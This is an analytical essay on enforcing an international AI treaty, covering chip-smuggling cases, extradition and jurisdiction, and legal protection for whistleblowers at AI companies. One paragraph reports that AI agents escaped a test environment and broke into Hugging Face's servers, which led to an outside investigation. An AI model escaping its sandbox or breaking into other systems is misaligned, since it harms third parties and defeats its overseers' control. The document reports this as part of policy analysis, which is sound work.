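In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with export offences involving Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never completed a property deal. The group allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China in two shipments (Fortune, 2025). Officers stopped two more shipments, which included 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the chips travelled through Malaysia and Thailand. Each export count carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department.

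Greg Lui, who ran Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and routes through other countries to send China more than $300 million worth of servers. Dennis traces the route through Kuala Lumpur. Lui has been charged but not convicted. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so any chips that reached China had been there for about two years before the arrest.

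### How much gets through

Dennis puts the total for these four cases at roughly $974 million, although this adds the value of goods in some cases to a sum of payments in another. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Hsu agreed to pay about $23,000 per chip, and at that price 140,000 chips would cost about $3.2 billion. The four cases cover shipments over about three years, yet their total is less than a third of that one-year figure.

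The estimate is very uncertain. If the low end of the range were right, a typical year's smuggling would be 10,000 chips costing only $230 million, and prosecutors would already have charged people over more than that. The low end now looks unlikely, because Lui's company alone allegedly shipped more than that in two years. The government probably physically stopped a far smaller share of the smuggled chips than the share that has led to charges.

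BIS has few staff to look for the rest. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to oversee exports of everything from machine tools to chemicals. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly spent thirteen times that budget on servers. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, but The Wire China described a steady exodus of staff since the start of 2025. BIS has tried to make the smugglers' usual routes harder to use. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except where the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

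Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper probably could not supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier developers need. That is reassuring if the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China, but much less so under the MIRI draft, whose limits are far lower. At the speeds the draft assumes, 7,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in about 40 hours. A covered chip cluster starts just above 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. All four prosecutions involved far larger quantities, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice two servers going missing.

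### The TSMC chips inside Huawei's processors

The largest known breach of the chip controls involved chip manufacturing rather than relabelled shipments. Since 2020 American rules had in effect barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. It matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei, and the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

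By then the dies had shipped. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of them. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so this was enough for up to a million processors. Even allowing for faulty units and the processors' lower speed, that is several times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a year of smuggling.

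Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more. Such a fine is possible because civil liability does not depend on what TSMC knew. A criminal case would require proving that someone at TSMC knew the sales were illegal, which is very difficult when the customer misrepresented itself.

### What Nvidia knew

Congress has been asking a similar question about Nvidia. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators pressed him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate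 Banking Committee*). Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

Mollman and Feldman report that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement describes the evidence so far, and the department is still investigating Megaspeed. The indictment alleging that Shao had disguised orders for Megaspeed came five days after the hearing.

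*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. A warning letter helped convict John Park, the grocery executive, because the food law did not require knowledge. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a general warning about a customer would probably not be enough for a criminal conviction. It would show that Nvidia had reason to ask questions, but prosecutors would still have to prove that someone knew a sale was illegal.

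### Lessons for an AI statute

If an AI statute required proof of wilfulness, prosecutors could convict people who move serial numbers with a hair dryer, but seldom the large companies that supply them. Recklessness would be a better standard for chip sales, as it is for training runs. It would cover a seller who had received a warning about a customer and shipped anyway. To deal with sellers who are merely careless, the statute could give chip sellers the same duty as cloud providers to check on their customers, and fine those who don't. The regulator would then have to prove only that the seller hadn't checked, which might overcome BIS's reluctance to fine companies without evidence of knowledge.

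Inspectors also need to do more than count servers. The dummy servers allegedly fooled the manufacturer's own auditors, who presumably knew what its products looked like. Switching on a random sample of the servers and running a calculation on them would have exposed the dummies within minutes. Declarations under the MIRI draft would provide little assurance without some check like this.

The slowness of prosecution is a harder problem. The boards that Hsu sent to Hong Kong in November 2024 held up to 480 H100s, which could pass the Strict Threshold in about 24 days. He pleaded guilty eleven months later. A prosecution that slow can punish the smuggler and may discourage others, but it comes too late to stop the training run. Detaining the chips before they leave the country would prevent the run, and agents in New Jersey were able to detain chips because someone told them where to look.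 Grunewald believes that person acted "out of the goodness of their heart". A bill before Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay for such tips.

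## Offenders abroad and governments that do not prosecute

American prosecutors have charged Ruei-Tsang Chang over the Super Micro servers, but they have not caught him. A charge achieves little while the accused stays in a country that will not hand them over. AI engineers can easily stay away, because they can run chips on another continent from a laptop. To punish someone abroad, a state needs legal grounds to try them and a way to bring them to court.

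### Grounds for a trial

Under international law, a state needs a recognised connection to a crime before it can try someone for it. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, sets out the usual connections in its *Commentary to the Draft Convention*.

The most common ground for jurisdiction is territory. A state may try anyone for a crime committed on its soil, generally even if only part of it happened there. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey tried the French officer on watch during the collision. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled the next year that Turkey could do so, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship.

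A state may also try its own nationals for what they do abroad, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to be able to do so. Under the protective principle, a state may try a foreigner whose act abroad threatens its security, for example by forging its currency. States agree less about whether a state may try foreigners for harming its nationals abroad. Under universal jurisdiction, any state may try a few crimes, such as piracy, genocide and war crimes, because of their nature alone. Most states that claim this power use it only when the suspect is in the country.

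Governments might want to apply the protective principle to AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, a large training run anywhere arguably threatens every state. Every state could then try every developer, which would amount to universal jurisdiction. The draft convention that the *Commentary* explains requires an intent to harm the state or its nationals, or to coerce the state, which few AI developers have.

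### A firm in A, an engineer in B and chips in C

Suppose a firm in state A wants to test a banned low-cost method of training models. It hires an engineer who is a citizen and resident of state B, and the engineer runs the experiment remotely on chips in state C. All three states are Parties and have made banned research a crime.

| State | What happened there | Whom it could charge | Main grounds |
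|---|---|---|---|
| A | Managers paid for and directed the work | The firm and its managers | Territory, nationality |
| B | The engineer sent the commands | The engineer | Territory, nationality |
| C | The chips did the computation | The data-centre owner, the engineer and the managers | Territory |

Three states can therefore prosecute, but each might decide that its part of the crime was too small to pursue. The managers in A could say they did no research, and the data-centre owner in C could say it only rented out chips.

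Article VIII, paragraph 4 of the MIRI draft is meant to stop states from using such excuses. It bars parties from assisting banned research, and its list of assistance includes funding and supervising the research (as happened in A) and hosting it or providing chips (as happened in C). Paragraph 3 already requires B to prevent the research itself. Scher and colleagues had almost exactly this example in mind, and say paragraph 4 makes each state responsible for preventing such activities on its own territory.

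The wording falls slightly short of that aim. Paragraph 4 forbids Parties themselves to fund or host banned research, but paragraph 3, which requires them to stop private firms from doing the research, doesn't mention funding or hosting. C could therefore argue that its government had hosted nothing. Paragraph 4 also doesn't cover an oversized training run that uses familiar methods. Negotiators could fix both problems by requiring each Party to punish anyone who knowingly funds, directs, hosts or supplies any violation of the agreement.

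### Extradition

If C wants to try the engineer, it has to ask B to hand the engineer over, which is called extradition. Most countries will extradite only if the conduct is a crime in both places, a condition known as dual criminality. Many also require that the crime carry at least a year in prison, so a Party that punished illegal training runs only with fines might be unable to extradite anyone for them.

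Extradition doesn't require the two countries' laws to match word for word. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, because American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about the company's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions, which Canada did not share. A Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the alleged conduct was fraud, a crime in both countries. If an AI developer lied to a cloud provider, prosecutors could ask for extradition for fraud, even from a country with no AI statute.

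Extradition can also depend on whether the act was already a crime in the requested country when it was committed. Spain asked Britain to extradite the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, but the House of Lords ruled in 1999 that he could not be extradited for most of the alleged torture, because torture abroad had become a crime in British law only in September 1988. Parties that lowered their FLOP limits on different dates would have the same problem with runs carried out between those dates.

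Many countries, including China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens. Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture therefore oblige a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite them or to send the case to its own prosecutors. One state can sue another to enforce this duty. Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, lived in Senegal for years while Belgium asked for his extradition on torture charges. Belgium sued, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ordered Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar sentenced him to life in prison in 2016.

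### The Dutchman who supplied Iraq

Dutch courts convicted Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold Iraq 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Saddam Hussein's government turned the chemical into mustard gas and used it against Iranians and Iraq's own Kurdish population. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist when he made the sales, so prosecutors charged him with complicity in war crimes and genocide.

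In December 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years, the maximum at the time, for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemicals for genocide, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. The presiding judge also rejected the excuse that the attacks would have happened without him, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. A dealer who supplied chips to a secret AI project would probably offer the same excuse.

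An appeal court raised Van Anraat's sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months because the proceedings had lasted so long, according to the International Crimes Database's *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat. v. The Netherlands*. He then argued at the European Court of Human Rights that the Netherlands could not convict an accomplice when it had no jurisdiction over Saddam and the other main offenders. The court rejected his case, according to JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010).

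A state can therefore punish its own citizen for supplying a foreign government, even if it cannot punish that government. But Dutch police arrested van Anraat only in December 2004, more than sixteen years after his last deliveries. He had spent much of that time in Iraq and returned to the Netherlands after the 2003 invasion. He might never have faced trial if Saddam had stayed in power.

### The French warrants for Bashar al-Assad

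In November 2023 French investigating judges issued warrants for President Bashar al-Assad of Syria, his brother Maher and two other officials, on charges of complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes. The charges concern an attack on 21 August 2013, when Syrian forces used the nerve agent sarin on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. A French-Syrian woman had filed a complaint in 2021, and her French nationality gave France jurisdiction.

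The French Court of Cassation annulled the arrest warrant for Assad in its *Ruling of 25 July 2025*, although he had lost power in December 2024. A serving president, prime minister or foreign minister has personal immunity from foreign courts for everything they do, however serious the crime. Assad was still president when the judges signed the warrant, so it was invalid from the start. The court noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no provision on immunity.

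Personal immunity ends when the leader leaves office. A former leader has only functional immunity, which protects official acts and also covers lower officials. On the same day, in a case against a former governor of Syria's central bank, the court ruled that functional immunity does not apply to international crimes. FIDH (2025), a human rights federation that took part in the case, called that decision a landmark. The ruling allowed investigating judges to issue a new warrant for Assad, which they did four days later.

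In *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity*, the legal scholar Miguel Lemos (2025) disputes the history behind the ruling. Lemos points out that Poland, Czechoslovakia and Belgium indicted Hitler during the Second World War, and that the UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuremberg principles in 1946. But Lemos concedes that so many states and courts now accept absolute immunity for serving leaders that it has become the law.

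These rules would protect officials even more in an AI case. The French court recognised exceptions to functional immunity only for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, so a minister who ordered an oversized training run could claim immunity even after leaving office. An AI treaty could remove this protection between Parties, since the French court accepts that states can agree to exceptions. Governments might agree to give up immunity for lower officials, but few would do so for their own president.

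Assad is in Moscow. Syria's new president asked Russia to hand him over in October 2025, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. In August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced him to death in his absence. *大马士革的死刑判决* (Xie, 2026) reported that the court sentenced seven others to death the same day and that only one of the eight was in the courtroom. If Assad ever reaches Europe, the death sentence may be an obstacle to extraditing him to Syria, because European countries do not extradite people to face execution.

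French prosecutors have had more success with one of the officials named in 2023, General Bassam al-Hassan. He had moved to Lebanon, where officers arrested him on a French warrant in November 2026. Lebanon handed him over on 2 December, according to ABC News' *Former Assad aide held in France over chemical attack that killed hundreds* (2026). France has placed him under formal investigation but has not yet tried him.

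### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

Van Anraat was a Dutch citizen, and the French case began with a French complainant. But if the engineer who ran the banned experiment in C travelled to state D, which has no connection with the crime, D would probably have no power to try them, and they would remain free unless another state requested extradition.

Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues (1998), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, proposed a treaty to close this gap for weapons makers. The treaty would make it a crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use such weapons, or to order or assist such work. A state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the crime took place. Acting in an official capacity or under orders would not be a defence,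 but suspects could escape conviction by showing that they reasonably believed their conduct was allowed.

Meselson and Robinson (2003), in a later paper also called *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, explained that national laws are not enough because they usually do not reach a visiting foreigner who helped make these weapons in their own country, where the government failed to act. The Netherlands presented the draft convention to a European Union working group in 2002, and the British government said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. The convention is still a proposal more than twenty years later.

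An AI treaty with the same rule would require D to act against the engineer. It would also let a hostile government arrest visiting researchers on a pretext. The Harvard Sussex draft lets states refuse extradition if they have substantial grounds to believe that the real motive is the suspect's nationality or political opinions, but that does not help someone the hostile government has already arrested. Days after Canada arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians and released them almost three years later, when she went home. A FLOP limit might make such abuse somewhat harder to disguise, because the government would have to identify a particular training run.

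### Superintelligence as a crime against humanity

The MIRI draft suggests going further and treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth" as a crime against humanity.

The present definition of crimes against humanity does not fit breaches of an AI treaty. Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, enslavement and torture. The accused must have committed one of these acts knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and the attack must follow the policy of a state or organisation.

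The Rome Statute's list of crimes against humanity does not include training an AI model. The list does cover "other inhumane acts", but these must intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury, and a training run that inspectors stop in time has hurt nobody. A prosecutor might charge attempted extermination, but would have to prove that the researcher meant to kill people or knew that deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. Most researchers neither intend nor expect anyone to die. The Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

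ICC members could add a new crime by a two-thirds majority, but it would bind only those that accepted it. The court can normally try only crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's national. The UN Security Council can refer other cases, but the United States and China, which are not ICC members, can each veto a referral. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several ICC judges. If A and B were members that had not accepted the new crime, the ICC could not try their nationals for it, even if C had accepted it and the computation took place there. The ICC could not try the firm either, because it has jurisdiction only over people. It would also need countries to make arrests.

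The comparison with chemical weapons also counts against the proposal. Meselson and Robinson note that the Rome Statute covers the use of such weapons but not their production or stockpiling. Treating the training of a model as a crime against humanity would be strange when manufacturing sarin is not yet an international crime at all. The label would have one practical advantage, since French courts deny functional immunity for crimes against humanity. But a separate treaty offence could achieve the same result by expressly removing immunity, without classifying a training run as an attack on civilians.

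### When the government protects the offender

These rules matter most when the offender's own government will not act. It may be protecting a favoured firm or running the illegal project itself. In either case, it can prevent a trial at home in three ways.

A government can stop its own prosecutors. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia, after Saudi officials threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. The House of Lords later ruled that the decision was lawful. If a country with independent courts can do this for an arms contract, it might well do so for an AI project it considers vital to national security.

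The government may also hold the evidence, since the logs and power records of a secret training run would be in its own buildings. The MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated monitoring there. Scher and colleagues defend this as a way to make the agreement acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, but these are also the bodies most likely to run a secret state project.

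Finally, an employee who takes classified logs to the police may be committing a crime under secrecy law. Secrecy law can also defeat a determined prosecutor. In 2003 CIA officers kidnapped an Egyptian cleric in Milan with Italian help. Italian prosecutors charged the head of Italy's military intelligence service, among others, but the government invoked state secrecy, and the case against him eventually failed.

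When a government does not prosecute an offender, foreign prosecutors can sometimes do so. BAE pleaded guilty in the United States in 2010 to charges that included misleading the American government, and paid a $400 million fine. An AI firm protected by its own government could face similar charges in any country where it rented chips or sold its services. Foreign prosecutors would have much less basis for charging a purely domestic state project.

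### Whether the risk of arrest abroad deters people

Even if the state is safe from prosecution, its officials and engineers may want to travel, study or retire abroad, so warrants could make them hesitate to join an illegal project. Gornall (2026) argues in *Could the extradition of a former Assad adviser unlock justice* that al-Hassan's case shows exile may no longer protect such people.

Exile in Lebanon did not protect al-Hassan, but Assad is still safe in Russia. Al-Hassan was arrested more than thirteen years after the attack, and he left Syria only because the government fell. Van Anraat also lost his protection when a government collapsed. An official who expects the regime to survive has little reason to worry about either case, and even one who takes the threat seriously will be only weakly deterred by punishment more than a decade away.

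The Milan kidnapping is a better guide to what staff of a stable and powerful state might face. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence in 2009, and none of them went to prison in Italy. But Portuguese police detained one of them, the former CIA officer Sabrina de Sousa, in 2015. She came close to extradition in 2017, before Italy's president reduced her sentence. For most of the others, the punishment was probably having to be careful about where they travelled.

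The risk of arrest abroad might matter more to AI researchers than to soldiers or spies. Many researchers work or studied abroad, and they have well-paid, legal alternatives. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and say that many people believe only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If the risk of arrest persuaded even fifty of those few hundred to refuse to join a secret project, the project could suffer. But a government can also confiscate researchers' passports or pressure them to take part.

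Prosecutors would also need the names of people working on a secret project, which would be hard to obtain. The French judges relied on years of work by victims and Syrian activists to reconstruct a chain of command. Warrants would work best at deterring people from joining. An engineer already in the project who feared arrest abroad would have a reason to stay at home and keep quiet, unless the treaty also offered leniency and asylum to those who came forward.

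## Legal protection for insiders who report violations

The MIRI draft offers asylum to people who report violations and, in Article X, paragraph 2, promises to protect them from dismissal, lawsuits and prison. Scher and colleagues included these protections because intelligence services may be unable to see inside a rival's military facilities, and some people who work there may themselves fear superintelligence. The nuclear inspection system also encourages people to report what they know, but Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection agreements would protect an informant whose own government retaliated.

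### What Article X promises

Article X covers anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a Party credible information about a violation. Employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials qualify, as do relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report. The violation may be completed, attempted or only planned. The draft's examples include concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training and false declarations. A whistleblower may also report any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, even if no other article forbids it.

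Parties must prohibit and prevent retaliation, including dismissal or blacklisting by an employer and visa cancellation or imprisonment by a government. Contract terms that limit protected disclosures (reports that people cannot legally be punished for making) are void.

The list of forbidden retaliation also includes "civil or criminal actions", and the draft does not explain how this applies to a whistleblower who took part in the violation. On a broad reading, the head of training at Larkfield AI, the invented firm with the 73-day illegal run, could finish the run, report it and avoid prosecution. Negotiators should specify that the protection covers only the act of reporting. Leniency rules could then deal with the whistleblower's own part in the crime.

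The Coalition Technical Body must run secure and confidential channels for reports, which can be anonymous, and each Party must set up a domestic channel that works with them. The Technical Body and the Parties may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. But paragraph 4 of the same article requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese run could not be sure which rule would prevail. An explicit exception for whistleblowers' identities would resolve the conflict.

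Parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment to cover AI whistleblowers. They also cite a 1949 American act that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act that offered up to 750 US visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

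A Party that mistreats a whistleblower, or leaks a protected identity, violates the agreement. The Executive Council can then demand extra monitoring, make the Party give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, just as they could block an inspection. In most countries, an engineer fired for reporting a violation could not sue under Article X until the legislature passed an implementing law.

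### Whether current laws would protect a Larkfield engineer

Suppose Larkfield's country has joined the treaty but has not yet passed the laws to implement it. The company's run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the treaty's limit but no national law. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips reports the run and is fired.

California's SB 53 has been in force since the beginning of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). Larkfield's run is far below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the firm's staff are not protected. Even at the largest companies, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors would not qualify, and an engineer who schedules training jobs probably would not either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower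 Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

An eligible employee may report that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise this threshold in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An older California law protects employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. It would cover the Larkfield engineer once a statute made the run illegal.

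The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a much wider group. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and suppliers' staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of a report. If a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

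The Larkfield engineer would still be unprotected in Europe, because the AI Act does not limit the size of a training run. That would change if the EU put the treaty's limits into its own law and listed that law under the Directive. The Directive protects reports of acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules as well as acts that break them. An engineer could then report that a company had split a run into small pieces, without first working out whether the split was technically legal.

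The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. A Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger clause is the most useful part, because an employee could rely on it when no law forbids the conduct. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the same standard for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

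The clause might cover the Larkfield engineer, but only if they reasonably believed that this particular run was dangerous. Larkfield would reply that other companies had already trained larger models without disaster. The university group would have an even stronger reply, because its run was a twentieth of the Strict Threshold. Once Congress made such runs illegal, the engineer could rely on the simpler ground that Larkfield had broken federal law.

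An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, the employee could ask for a jury trial in federal court. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay and compensation for other losses. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

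AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed several changes to the bill. It wants the remedies to mention equity, because AI engineers receive much of their pay in company shares. It also wants companies that retaliate to be fined up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue for each violation. Under the current bill, a company would pay only what it owes the whistleblower, which is a negligible sum for a large developer.

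Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill, S. 1792, in May 2025. A Republican and a Democrat introduced a matching bill in the House, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. In a letter publicised by Grassley's office, 22 groups urged the responsible committee to act. By June 2026 the committee had taken no recorded action, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). S. 1792 will lapse if it does not pass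 before the current Congress ends in early January.

Another draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. But Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it might override parts of SB 53.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Engineer protected while the run is legal at home? | Once national law bans the run? | If the engineer tells only the treaty body? |
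|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No | No, but California's general law would help | No |
| EU Directive and AI Act | In force | No | Yes, if the EU lists the new law | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in committee | Only if the run is a substantial and specific danger | Yes | No |
| Article X of the MIRI draft | Proposal | Promised by the state, but probably not enforceable in court | Yes, if the law includes Article X | Yes |

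The last column shows the most serious gap for a treaty. The three national and European texts list the authorities to which a whistleblower may report, and none includes an international body outside the EU. Larkfield could therefore lawfully dismiss the engineer for contacting the Technical Body, even in a country where the run was a crime. To prevent this, a Party would have to add the Technical Body to its own list.

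### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though almost $2 million was at stake. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements that May, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

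Both Article X and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop a company from using such a contract to prevent a protected report, but neither would have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to warn the public. Article X protects only reports to the coalition or a Party, and the American bill protects only reports to officials, Congress and the employer, so a company could still use its contract against someone who spoke to a newspaper. The EU Directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have not acted within the time allowed or when the public faces imminent danger. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, which would give the authorities a reason to deal with reports promptly.

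### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The more recent case concerns information shared with an outside evaluator. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

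*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They also fear that the company's statements about them have discouraged former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

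The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But even if the researchers' account is correct, the law might not protect what they told METR. SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act cover reports to government bodies and to people inside the company, and METR is neither. Article X would cover reports to METR only if the coalition had appointed it. Concerns that the researchers had raised with their managers would be easier to protect.

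This gap matters because outside evaluators may be the first people a worried employee can talk to. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) describes the firings as a sign that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers. Their letter cannot oblige OpenAI to do so. Under an AI treaty, the Technical Body could approve evaluators to receive reports, and national law could then protect employees who spoke to them. AIWI's proposal to protect everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement would probably cover the evaluators' own staff too.

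### Three insiders from state weapons programmes

Employment law would be little use to someone working on a secret government project. Three well-known cases from other weapons programmes suggest what such a person could achieve by reporting a violation and what they might suffer for it.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, and later had the job of keeping foreign spies from detecting traces of its work. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had secretly developed a new and more powerful nerve agent while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the next month and charged him with revealing state secrets. His closed trial began in January 1994, but prosecutors dropped the case in March after protests in Russia and abroad. He later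 moved to the United States.

His warning had little immediate effect on the treaty. Governments signed the Convention four months after the article appeared, but the Parties did not add the new agents, the Novichoks, to its schedules until 2019. The article had not given their chemical structures, which Mirzayanov published in a book in 2008.

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. He defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989, after the Canadian embassy had reportedly turned him away. He told British intelligence that the programme was about ten times larger than Western governments had thought and that its scientists were working on plague that antibiotics could not treat.

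The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could check Pasechnik's account. Britain and the United States instead pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Russian military never opened its biological laboratories to Western inspectors, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had stopped. Pasechnik stayed in Britain, worked as a scientist and died in 2001.

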